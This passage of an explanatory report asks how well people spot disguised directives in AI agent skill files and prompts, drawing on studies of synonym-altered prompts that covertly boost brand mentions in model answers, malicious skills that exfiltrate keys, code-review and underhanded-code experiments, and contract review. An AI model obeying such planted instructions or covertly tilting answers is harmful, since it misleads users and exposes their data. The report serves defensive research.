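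Eight questions about six products make 48 comparisons between original and altered versions. In 42 of them the two were statistically equivalent, including all 12 on whether the prompt seemed biased or had anything odd about it. Two comparisons were inconclusive and four showed a real difference. In three of those four, people preferred the altered version or the answer it produced. The alteration counted against a prompt only once, when readers rated the altered request for a games console 0.8 points less clear on a seven-point scale. (One of the researchers' printed examples, also about consoles, replaces "diverse" with "dissimilar", which does read strangely.)

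"Equivalent" here means that the study ruled out a medium-sized difference. The groups were too small to rule out a small one, so a few participants could have become suspicious without changing that result. There was no sign that the altered prompts looked any worse, but they often had a large effect on what people took from the answers. The table shows the share of participants who would have picked the promoted brand and the share who listed it among the recommendations, first with the original prompt and then with the altered one.

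| Product or service | Would pick the brand | Noticed the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 25% → 57% | 34% → 80% |
| Internet provider | 24% → 39% (not significant) | 46% → 78% |
| Parcel delivery | 11% → 41% | 23% → 59% |
| Games console | 0% → 11% | 18% → 65% |
| Investment platform | 14% → 40% | 38% → 58% |
| Laptop | 5% → 7% (not significant) | 61% → 74% (not significant) |

The promoted brand became more noticeable in five of the six categories, but these six were not typical. Lin and colleagues produced 1,809 altered shopping prompts for each model, and for the human test they picked pairs with the largest effects, in product categories that people cared about. Across all the prompts with reasonable room for an increase, mentions of the brand rose by an average of 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest rise in the experiments was about 78 points.

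Choosing the best cases represents an attack fairly, because an attacker would do the same, but it's a poor guide to how much a randomly chosen synonym matters. The models were also small and open, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the answers in the human test came from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. We don't know how much a leading model of late 2026 would respond to the same trick.

The readers of the READMEs missed something visible in the text. With the synonyms, it's hard to say what a better reader would have done differently. Participants in the synonym experiment were even asked directly about bias, which is closer to an auditor's question than anything in the README experiment, and it made no difference. Nobody saw the two versions side by side, but a comparison would only have shown which words had changed, not which company benefited from replacing "ultimate" with "superior". The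 researchers themselves found that out by collecting 1,000 answers to each prompt.

The altered prompts used synonyms to make a model more likely to name a brand when a question called for naming brands. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether synonyms could make an agent do something very different, such as upload someone's passwords, so their results don't show that every harmful directive can be hidden this way. But reading the prompt looks close to useless for detecting undisclosed advertising or an attempt to tilt an answer on a political question. The researchers tried the political case on models but, to avoid doing harm, not on people.

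### Security researchers without an answer key

People with security training who know they are looking for malice should do better, but it is hard to find out whether they do. The closest thing to a test is the review of 359 flagged skills by Etteib and colleagues, discussed earlier. The two reviewers read the full text of each skill so that the passages their detector had picked out wouldn't steer them, and they disagreed about 121 of them.

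The reviewers agreed on 66% of the skills, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. The paper has an unfilled placeholder where kappa should be, but we can estimate it roughly from the cases the reviewers agreed on, which were 131 malicious skills, 80 offensive tools and 27 false alarms. If each reviewer used the three labels in those proportions across all the skills, chance alone would produce about 43% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.4, which many researchers would call moderate at best.

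The reviewers' disagreement may partly reflect how the skills were selected. The 359 they reviewed were the suspicious ones left from almost 135,000, after the easy, obviously harmless cases had been removed. It's also unclear what the reviewers disagreed about. Etteib and colleagues describe the boundary of what counts as malicious as "genuinely ambiguous" for offensive security tools, and two people can agree about what a password-cracking tool does but classify it differently. Still, the disputed cases are too many to ignore. The detector's reported precision of 83% excludes them, and between 36% and 70% of the reviewed skills would count as malicious, depending on how those cases were resolved.

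The labels from Liu and colleagues rest on more evidence, because Liu's team confirmed that skills were malicious by what the skills did when run, while Etteib and colleagues worked from text alone. Liu's team also used a definition based on a list of kinds of behaviour. People who share a definition and a record of the evidence should find it easier to agree with each other, but an outsider might still disagree with them.

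Yang and colleagues, who were outside the original teams, rechecked two sets of skills. Of the 157 that Liu's team had confirmed as malicious, they judged 34 benign and classed another 28 as "risky" or "suspicious". The second set came from Guo and colleagues. Two doctoral researchers, each with at least four years of experience in security research, had checked every skill in it and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Of the 193 skills left after removing duplicates, Yang's team accepted 148 as malicious and judged 19 benign. Yang's team therefore rejected 39% of the first set of expert labels and 23% of the second, though nothing shows that its own judgments were right either.

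Some of this comes from different definitions. Etteib and colleagues count a skill as malicious if its behaviour would harm the person installing it, that person's computer, or the agent's intended operation. Yang and colleagues go by what the skill's author intended, but the file often doesn't show that. One skill that Yang's team discusses makes phone calls on the user's behalf and sends an access key to an outside server. The server belongs to the company that issued the key, and sending it back is how the user logs in. A reader who doesn't know who runs the server can't tell this from theft.

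The same difficulty appears in research on milder problems. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), three people judged each of 87 possible weaknesses that a scanner had found in apparently harmless skills. All three confirmed 50 of them, two out of three confirmed another 24, and a majority rejected the remaining 13. None of the 87 looked like a deliberate attack, so the reviewers' disagreements were about whether something was a weakness, not whether it was malicious. In *SkillPrivus* (2026), three annotators judged whether skills used people's data appropriately. They agreed 83.4% of the time, but the average kappa of 0.478 implies that they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance, because nearly all the uses were appropriate.

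People who merge other teams' labels end up with many doubtful cases. *MaliciousSkillBench* began with 182,699 records, of which 8,779 had enough support to be labeled "malicious" and 29,840 were labeled "uncertain", more than three uncertain records for every malicious one. This ratio exaggerates how often people would disagree, because many of the uncertain records are only ambiguous scanner warnings and the compilers deliberately chose the most cautious label each time.

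"Harmful" seems to have an agreed meaning in some cases. Nobody in this literature defends a skill that claims to back up private keys but sends them to a stranger. The disagreements are mostly about tools made for attacking other people's systems, honest but reckless work, and unexplained content whose purpose nobody can establish. These disagreements matter less to a user choosing a skill, who can ask "do I want this to run on my computer?" and turn down all three without deciding what the author intended, than to a marketplace, which has to decide that when it removes a skill and bans its author.

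### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that the usual advice depends on. Researchers would give people a mix of clean and tampered instruction files, tell them that some might contain malicious instructions, and count how many tampered files they caught and how many clean files they wrongly flagged. Kao and colleagues list this experiment among the important next steps after their own, along with testing professional developers and security engineers.

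Expert labelling is no substitute for testing whether people can find planted directives. For *MalSkills*, two reviewers with four and two years of security experience confirmed 400 of 620 flagged skills, and their verdict became the standard of truth. If a disguised directive fooled both of them, the skill would be labelled harmless and the error would go undetected. Guo and colleagues came closer to such a test by having two reviewers examine 300 skills with deliberately constructed attacks. But the purpose was to check an automated verifier, and the reviewers had a record of what each skill did when it ran, which someone deciding from the text whether to install a skill would not have.

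An alert reader might find 20% of disguised directives or 90%, and no direct measurement rules out either figure. There is some reason to expect a rate well above the one Kao and colleagues found. Several of their planted instructions would be hard to justify once a reader asked why an installation guide needed a private file, and experiments on code review suggest that reviewers find considerably more security flaws when told to look for them. However, even interruptive alerts left most of Li and colleagues' participants unaware. Alert readers may also flag many honest files, and there are no figures on how often this happens. Better evidence on people who know they are looking for something planted comes from program code, where researchers and contest organisers have been hiding flaws from reviewers for years.

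## What do underhanded-code contests and code review experiments show?

### A contest for innocent-looking code

Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest (2015) write a program in the language C that solves a simple problem and reads clearly but covertly does something malicious. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, founded the contest. In earlier rounds, the programs miscounted votes and skimmed money from financial transactions.

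For the 2015 round, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Entrants had to imagine two countries that destroy nuclear warheads under each other's inspection. A full scan of a warhead would reveal secrets about its design, so a program compares the scan with a trusted reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants wrote the comparison code, which had to work properly on ordinary scans but give a false "yes" under unusual conditions that the inspected country could arrange. That country could then destroy fakes and keep its real weapons. The problem was realistic because there were no standards at the time for writing or reviewing such code, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

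Short, readable programs earned more points, and so did flaws that would rarely show up by accident. Tricks that relied on the reader mistaking one character for another counted for as much as tricks that relied on a quirk of the language. The rules also rewarded flaws that the author could pass off as honest mistakes if they were found. Finding such a flaw is less useful to the defender, because the reviewer will correct it but has no good reason to distrust the author, who can try again in the next version. Harmful directives in instruction text can also pass as mistakes, since an overly broad list of files or an outdated address looks like carelessness.

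Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries. About a third used the same trick of letting a calculation produce an undefined value that the program would then treat as a match. Most of these missed the shortlist, some because they left out a safety check that C programmers know to look for. Craver also found it somewhat suspicious that one program copied its data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would have been enough.

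*Faking Fissile Material*, by the winning program's author, Åkesson (2016), reports that the program has only 66 lines of source code. It compares the scans by a standard method, but two parts of the program make different assumptions about how the computer stores numbers, so one part misinterprets data from the other. Craver wrote that a reader who overlooks this mismatch will find nothing else in the code that looks even slightly suspicious. Checking one line at a time is a poor way to find such a flaw, because the reviewer has to notice that two reasonable pieces of code don't fit together. A skill folder with several files could have the same problem if one file relies on something that another file defines.

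Åkesson's program shows that short, readable code can mislead, so a short, readable skill file isn't necessarily safe. The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss such a flaw, because the judges knew that every entry had one. They first read each entry without its explanation, which entrants had to submit in a separate file, but Craver doesn't report how many flaws they found at that stage. The winner was the best of more than 40 attempts by enthusiasts, so it shows what a patient and talented attacker can do, whereas many real attackers don't try to hide at all.

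As of early December 2026, nobody seems to run an equivalent contest for prompts, in which entrants would write instructions that look harmless to a person but covertly misdirect a model. The big prompt contests test models instead of readers. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues collected more than 563,000 prompt injections and 118,000 defences from players of an online game called Tensor Trust. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes another contest, which aimed partly to teach people about injections that reach a model through outside data. An attack can win contests like these even if it would look absurd to any human reader. An underhanded-prompt contest would be cheap to run. It would also produce the missing hit rate if the organisers mixed the entries with clean prompts and gave them to readers who didn't know which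 were which.

### A planted bug in a voting program

In 2007, the computer scientists Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner tested whether expert reviewers could find a bug planted on purpose. The test used Pvote, Yee's voting program, which its developers had tried to make as secure and easy to verify as they could. Wagner later described the set-up in a message that appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013).

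The team added a bug to the finished program and told the reviewers that a particular stretch of 100 lines contained at least one. The team chose a bug that would go undetected in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast a few ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. The reviewers got a document with a detailed argument that Pvote was secure, and they could ask the team questions, but the team warned them to treat its members as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the team promised truthful answers about anything the reviewers could check mechanically or in an independent source, such as how the programming language works.

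Wagner's message invited new readers to try the puzzle and doesn't give the original reviewers' results. The design is still instructive because the Pvote team inserted a flaw into honest code, whereas Åkesson built his whole program around a deception. That makes the Pvote test closer to the case of the presentation skill, which an attacker copied and changed by adding three lines. The reviewers also had advantages that a marketplace moderator lacks. They knew there was a bug, knew roughly where it was, and could question the people who put it there. It would be very bad news for ordinary review if experts missed a bug under these conditions, but finding it would be little evidence that a moderator could do the same with a folder of unknown files and no particular reason to suspect it.

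The warning about lying is worth copying for skills, since their authors also write the descriptions and any promises about privacy.

### What happens when reviewers look for security flaws

The README readers in the last section were checking for clarity, so we don't know how much better they would have done if someone had mentioned security. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect directly for code. The researchers asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. Most participants were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It could write users' private details into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

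The researchers gave everyone the same code to review but randomly varied the instructions. Some reviewers got no special instructions. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of these also got a checklist with either 22 items or seven chosen to fit this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
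| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but its own count is 28 out of 41.)

Braz and colleagues summarise the effect as making reviewers "eight times more likely" to find a flaw. This is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of probabilities. Across both flaws, reviewers with no special instructions found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), while those simply asked, in a few sentences, to look for security problems found 44 of 82 (54%), between four and five times as often.

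Participants who were told to look for security problems still missed about half of the flaws. Those with no special instructions who missed the log flaw most often said they had been concentrating on something else. Those looking for security problems who missed the password flaw most often said they lacked knowledge or experience. These answers suggest that an instruction can redirect reviewers' attention without giving them the knowledge they need, such as that MD5 is unsafe. The only person who found the log flaw without a prompt worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of leak. Two security engineers who tried the task before the experiment found both flaws.

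The checklists had no significant effect, even though both covered the planted flaws. This may be because reviewers who were already looking for security problems knew most of what was on the lists, but nobody has established this.

The participants were volunteers, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, so those who finished may have been more diligent than most reviewers. The researchers also didn't test a version of the code without security problems, so we don't know how often people looking for such problems would report them falsely.

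### Familiar flaws and unfamiliar ones

An experiment from 2021 shows how much reviewers' chances of finding a flaw depend on whether they have met that kind of flaw before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people about 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays. 80 of them received code that allowed *SQL injection*, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary form. The other 66 received code that accepted negative numbers, so an employee who bought a negative number of extra days off would receive money instead of paying it.

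Both flaws come from failing to check what a user types in, and neither takes deep expertise to understand. Yet 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection on their first attempt, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the problem with negative numbers. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, raising the total to 81%, and seven more found the negative-number flaw, raising that total to 32%.

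So about two thirds of these reviewers missed an unfamiliar flaw in a short piece of code, even after learning that there was something to find. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that people were taking the task seriously, and eight participants said they had mistaken it for the vulnerability. An auditor of a skill file could similarly find one sloppy instruction and conclude that it explains what felt wrong.

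Instruction text has familiar and unfamiliar tricks too. Many readers would probably recognise a line that tells an agent to disregard its other rules, just as programmers recognise SQL injection. But a backup step that sends files to the wrong place has no standard appearance, so the reader has to imagine how someone could abuse it, which most people failed to do with negative holidays.

An organisation also cannot find out whether its reviewers think about security by asking them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed roughly 180 developers about what they focus on when reviewing code. Nine mentioned security, but after the survey brought up the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

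### False alarms, and a real project

In an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds, including SQL injection. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to raise more false alarms. As with automated detectors, some of the people who catch the most may simply be quicker to report a problem.

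In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota also ran an unannounced test on a real project, sending patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether deliberately flawed changes would get through. They sent five patches from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The Linux Foundation's technical board later reviewed the university's contributions and found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel (TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). However, five patches are far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch such flaws, and a patch can fail to get in without anyone noticing the flaw.

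### Checking the work of a coding agent

People who use coding agents now spend much of their time judging work they didn't write. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well they do it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks didn't reveal, in the last two. The researchers told participants at the start that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

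Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%) and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is almost no evidence that a file is safe. Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference could be time spent repairing the defect after finding it.

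Most of the misses weren't due to laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect. The researchers followed each case to see where it went wrong:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
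| Tested something specific to the task, but the wrong thing | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Recognised and fixed the defect | 26 |

(The table covers 69 of the 71 cases. In the other two, the participant fixed the defect by another route, once by reading and editing the code directly, which brings the number of fixes to 28.)

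One task shows why general checks fail. The agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Someone auditing a skill faces a similar choice between rereading the file to see if it looks all right and checking where the backup step sends the files.

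The 39% is an average over defects that varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in the hardest task, although the researchers hadn't noticed such a gap when they piloted the study. A different choice of defects could have produced a much higher or lower overall figure. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

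Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, it is worrying for moderators, who may read hundreds of harmless skills between two harmful ones.

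### How far code resembles instruction text

A reviewer who knows a programming language's rules and the machine a program runs on can usually work out what the program will do. The rules aren't perfectly fixed, and the Underhanded C Contest even allowed for bugs that work only on certain processors. No such rules determine what a model does with an English sentence. Two models may respond differently to the same skill file, and so may one model on two occasions. Code reviewers' hit rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often people would catch wording with unforeseen effects, like the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

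Programmers can also test their code. A competent attacker picks a flaw that passes the obvious tests, as the Pvote team did. But once someone thinks of the right test, such as checking whether the refund is zero, the result is usually clear. An agent, by contrast, might follow a planted instruction on only some runs. If it does so half the time, a single trial has a 50% chance of missing the behaviour, and five trials have about a 3% chance, assuming that the trials are independent and meet the conditions that trigger the instruction.

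In other ways, prose should be easier to audit than code. The negative-number flaw was an omission, and missing lines are hard to notice. A disguised directive usually has to tell the agent to do something, so the attacker must write at least part of it in the file. Auditing prose may also take less specialist knowledge. A reviewer has to have learned that MD5 is unsafe, but most people can see that a calculator shouldn't connect to a stranger's computer, provided the file describes the connection in words they understand.

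The flaws in the experiments by Braz and colleagues were also common programming mistakes, and the researchers made no special effort to disguise them. A directive written to get past a reader should be harder to catch. But some of the reviewers knew there was a flaw in the code, which was only about 140 lines long, and hardly any auditor of skill files has that advantage.

From this evidence, it seems reasonable to guess that an alert reader would find a disguised directive about half the time. The rate could be around 80% for a trick the reader has seen before and a third or less for a new one. These figures come from programmers reading code, and prose differs enough from code that the guess could be well off in either direction.

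## What do studies of contract reading and legal review show?

Contracts are closer to instruction text than program code is. They consist of ordinary sentences, often run to many pages, and can change in effect when two or three words change. Researchers have also measured how many people open contracts at all, which the code experiments left out.

### Terms that almost nobody opens

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. In a 2009 version of the study, with a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had the licence open for at least a second. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of slightly suspicious products,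 such as free software, so they seem to have had some sense of where the risk was.

Bakos and colleagues tested an old argument in economics that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because sellers don't want to lose those readers as customers. In one well-known numerical example, this works if a third of buyers are informed. In the study, 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence, and the researchers estimated that a seller would do better to lose all of those shoppers than to offer a single costly term in the buyer's favour.

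A few readers could do more good with harmful skills than with contracts, since one convincing report might get a skill removed. Suppose that 0.2% of the people who install a skill read it, and that half of them spot a hidden directive and report it. Then one installer in 1,000 sends a report. The chance of at least one report is about 10% after 100 installations and 63% after 1,000. Reports would eventually protect later users, but on average about 1,000 people would install the skill before the first one. Programmers may well open skill files more often than shoppers open licences, but nobody seems to have measured this.

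Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms included clauses that no attentive reader could take for normal. The terms allowed the network to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child. The participants were undergraduates, and nine (1.7%) raised concerns about the child clause, according to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. In the published results, 93% agreed to the terms. In a later study, 83.4% of participants accepted a clause that required users to give up a kidney, arm or leg, according to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022).

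These figures mostly show that people didn't read the terms, so they are weak evidence of what people would have noticed if they had. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would take about 16 minutes to read, enough time for roughly a twentieth of the text. Legal prose is also unusually hard to understand. A few participants may have seen the clause about the child, taken it for a joke and said nothing. An attacker has little need to disguise a directive if the victims don't open the file.

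### Dangerous clauses in familiar wording

*Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) identified 17 kinds of dangerous wording in government bond contracts. Such wording can lie dormant for years, until a government struggles to pay and one side uses it as leverage. In a random sample of 100 bonds from 2020 to 2022, each contract contained about nine of the 17 kinds. These contracts ought to get a much closer reading than software licences, because governments borrow billions through them and expensive lawyers work on every one.

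One of these landmines is in the clause where a government gives up its immunity from lawsuits. Typically, the government gives it up as far as "permitted by the laws of such jurisdiction", meaning the place where it is sued. Other contracts use the phrase "permitted by applicable law", which could include the government's own law. Read literally, this wording would let the government take back its promise by passing a statute.

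Another involves the power to correct a "manifest error" in the contract. Normally a trustee, who is supposed to act for the investors, must agree to the correction. In the dangerous version, the government can make the correction itself, along with any other change that in its "sole opinion" does no material harm to investors. This version appeared in 20% of a sample of bonds from 1990 to 1995 and in 67% of those from 2020 to 2022. Ukraine's bonds required the trustee's agreement in 2002, 2005, 2010 and early 2014. By 2018, after Russia's first invasion, the government could decide alone.

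Scott and colleagues think many of these changes are deliberate, because the wording is too specific to be a slip and favours the government, whose lawyers propose most of the edits. Poorer countries, which have more reason to expect trouble repaying, averaged 3.0 such clauses per bond, compared with 1.6 for richer ones. But the 31 specialist lawyers they interviewed mostly rejected this explanation. One said the most he had seen was a government's lawyer not fighting hard to fix an error that helped the client, and another said some of the vague wording was an open compromise to finish a deal. The statistics are also inconclusive, since governments with the most frequently used law firms had no more of these clauses than others. An earlier post by Gulati (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, favoured random mutation as the explanation for changes in a different bond clause. Intent seems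 plausible in some cases, such as Ukraine's, but unproven for the group as a whole.

The changes were easy to miss, whether or not anyone planned them. Lawyers work from a checklist of clauses that every international bond should have, and someone looking for a waiver of immunity will find one in both versions. The rest of the document looks like the last contract, which nobody had complained about. Deals also have to close while market conditions are good, and the banks that sell the bonds hold them only briefly, which gives them little reason to study what would happen in a default ten years later.

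Comparing a new draft with the previous contract reveals a new phrase only the first time it appears. The banks' lawyers can see the phrase when the government's lawyers first propose it, but if it gets through, it becomes part of the starting text for the next bond and no longer shows up as a change. A moderator who compares each version of a skill only with the one before would have the same problem, but a comparison with a trusted original would still reveal the change.

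The direction of the errors suggests that reviewers mostly find what they have a reason to look for. Scott and colleagues also tracked three drafting mistakes that could hurt the government. One fell from 31% of bonds in the early 1990s to 3% in 2020–22, another from 26% to 11%, and the third barely changed. Of the eight landmines that favour the government, seven became more common, although some of the increases could be due to chance. The investors who would bear the cost weren't present when the banks' lawyers reviewed the bonds. Users of a skill are also absent when a marketplace reviews it, and a moderator judged mainly on how fast they clear the queue may likewise have little reason to look for directives that harm those users.

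Investors apparently hadn't noticed the landmines on their own. When articles in the *Financial Times* described landmines in particular countries' bonds, prices jumped every time, according to the researchers' preliminary results. Russian bonds traded normally until the 2022 invasion of Ukraine made a default likely. People then reread the contracts and found more than half a dozen landmines.

None of this shows how often lawyers find dangerous clauses. The researchers collected the 17 landmines from disputes, and the specialists they interviewed knew of others, bringing the total above 40. We also can't tell how often a lawyer read a dangerous clause and misjudged it, or how often nobody read it closely. Even when everyone knows a clause is dangerous, it may stay in place. In 2011, creditors who had refused a settlement with Argentina won in court with a novel reading of a clause that most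 lawyers had considered harmless. The ruling eventually forced a settlement worth billions. According to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017), meaningful revisions to the clause didn't begin to appear in new bonds until late 2014.

### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and memos for the ones that matter to the case. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well such a search worked on about 40,000 documents in the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case searched the collection by keyword. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. They stopped only when they stated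 in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then randomly sampled parts of the collection that the searches had missed but that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. They gave these samples to the lawyers to judge, without telling them where the documents came from. Across 40 requests, the searches had found, on average, at most 20% of the relevant documents.

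The lawyers were so wrong because they saw only what the search returned, and 79% of that was relevant. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents. A search like theirs would return about 253 documents, 200 of them relevant. The lawyer would be pleased with those results and would not see the 800 relevant documents that the search missed.

The search failed, though the lawyers may have judged the documents they read very well. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a person reading a whole skill file would spot a directive. It is much more relevant to a marketplace whose moderators read only the skills flagged by a scanner. The moderators could judge nearly all of those skills correctly, and believe the process works well, while most harmful skills go unread. To find out whether this was happening, they would have to read a random sample of the skills the scanner let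 through, as Pandey and colleagues did.

### When reviewers disagree, is one of them wrong?

Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, describe a client that had seven teams of lawyers read the same 28,000 documents to help it choose a review company. Five teams came from review companies and two from law firms. All seven had the same coding manual and about three hours of training on the subject, but one team marked 23% of the material as relevant and another marked 54%. All seven agreed on only 43% of the document groups (an email and its attachments counted as one group). The client couldn't pick a winner because it didn't trust either law firm's answers enough to use them as the standard.

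Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for a company that sold software for this kind of review, attribute the disagreement to the nature of the task, arguing that many documents are ambiguous. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, offer a simpler explanation, that people make mistakes. To show that disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity, they asked 11 experts in legal document review to pick out which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Measuring each T with a ruler would have given the correct answer, but the experts weren't allowed to use one. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and they disagreed with each other about as much as document reviewers do.

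Grossman and Cormack's main evidence comes from a 2009 exercise organised by a US government standards institute. Reviewers judged a sample of documents for each of seven mock lawsuit requests. The teams taking part could appeal any decision, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. Grossman and Cormack re-read a random sample of the decisions the senior lawyer had reversed. In more than 90% of these cases, they thought one answer was clearly right and the other clearly wrong.

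Both of them helped to run the exercise, and they were judging by their own lights, so the 90% needs some caution. But their counts also make it possible to calculate hit rates for the first reviewers, if the senior lawyer's rulings and all the decisions that nobody appealed were correct:

| Subject of the request | Relevant documents | Found by the first reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with financial analysts | 185 | 100% |
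| Energy schedules and bids | 799 | 94% |
| Football, including gambling on it | 1,040 | 88% |
| A type of accounting transaction | 2,097 | 78% |
| Prepaid commodity deals | 341 | 70% |
| Whether the company would meet its forecasts | 248 | 25% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 224 | 25% |
| All seven | 4,934 | 78% |

The first reviewers also wrongly marked about 3.7% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. These overall rates resemble those of the careful reader in the first section's worked example, but they are probably better than the true rates, because any mistake that nobody appealed counts as a correct decision. The perfect score in the top row could mean only that no team challenged those decisions successfully. The variation between subjects is more informative than the average. Reviewers doing the same kind of work found nearly everything on one subject and a quarter on another,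 so a hit rate measured on one kind of hidden directive could be badly wrong for another kind.

Oversights may also explain some of the disagreement between Etteib and colleagues' two reviewers about which suspicious skills were malicious. The cause matters because reviewers can correct an oversight by checking the evidence again, but they may still disagree after a long discussion if they define "malicious" differently.

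Even so, disagreement among readers limits what anyone can measure. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) cite an older estimate that the best a search can usefully do is find 65% of relevant documents with 65% of its results relevant, because people agree only about that well. Cormack and Grossman report that newer methods do considerably better.

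### Lawyers compared with software

With the newer methods, a lawyer typically judges a small part of the collection, and software uses those judgements to classify the rest. In a later book chapter, Grossman and Cormack conclude that some of these methods are cheaper and more accurate than having people read every document. Keeling, Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021) disagree, and defend their 2020 article, which reported that review by lawyers significantly improves on software alone. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet are consultants who advise law firms on this technology. Grossman and Cormack (2021) had objected that a material error called the article's results into question. They had also pointed to a study in which people who screened the software's selections raised the proportion of relevant documents in the final set but threw out some relevant ones.

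Given that last finding, both sides could be partly right, since removing irrelevant documents does improve the quality of what remains. In a security review, though, wrongly removing relevant documents matters more. If a scanner flags 90% of harmful skills and moderators wrongly clear a fifth of those, the whole process catches 72%.

The best-known comparison of lawyers and software at reviewing contracts dates from 2018 and is now mainly of historical interest. LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, tested its product against 20 US lawyers at spotting legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements. The software averaged 94% accuracy and the lawyers 85%. The software took 26 seconds, while the lawyers took an average of 92 minutes. LawGeex chose the task, and the contracts were short and very standard, which suited its product.

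In early 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared several legal AI products with lawyers on a wider range of work. The products did better than the lawyers at answering questions about documents, but the lawyers did better at redlining, which involves finding and proposing changes to a contract. Language models have improved so much since then that the lawyers' lead may have gone. Neither test asked anyone to find a clause that someone had disguised, so a high score doesn't show that lawyers or software would notice a phrase like "applicable law" in the wrong place. (People may also trust a program's verdict too readily, which is a separate problem.)

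### Looking for words that a program inserted

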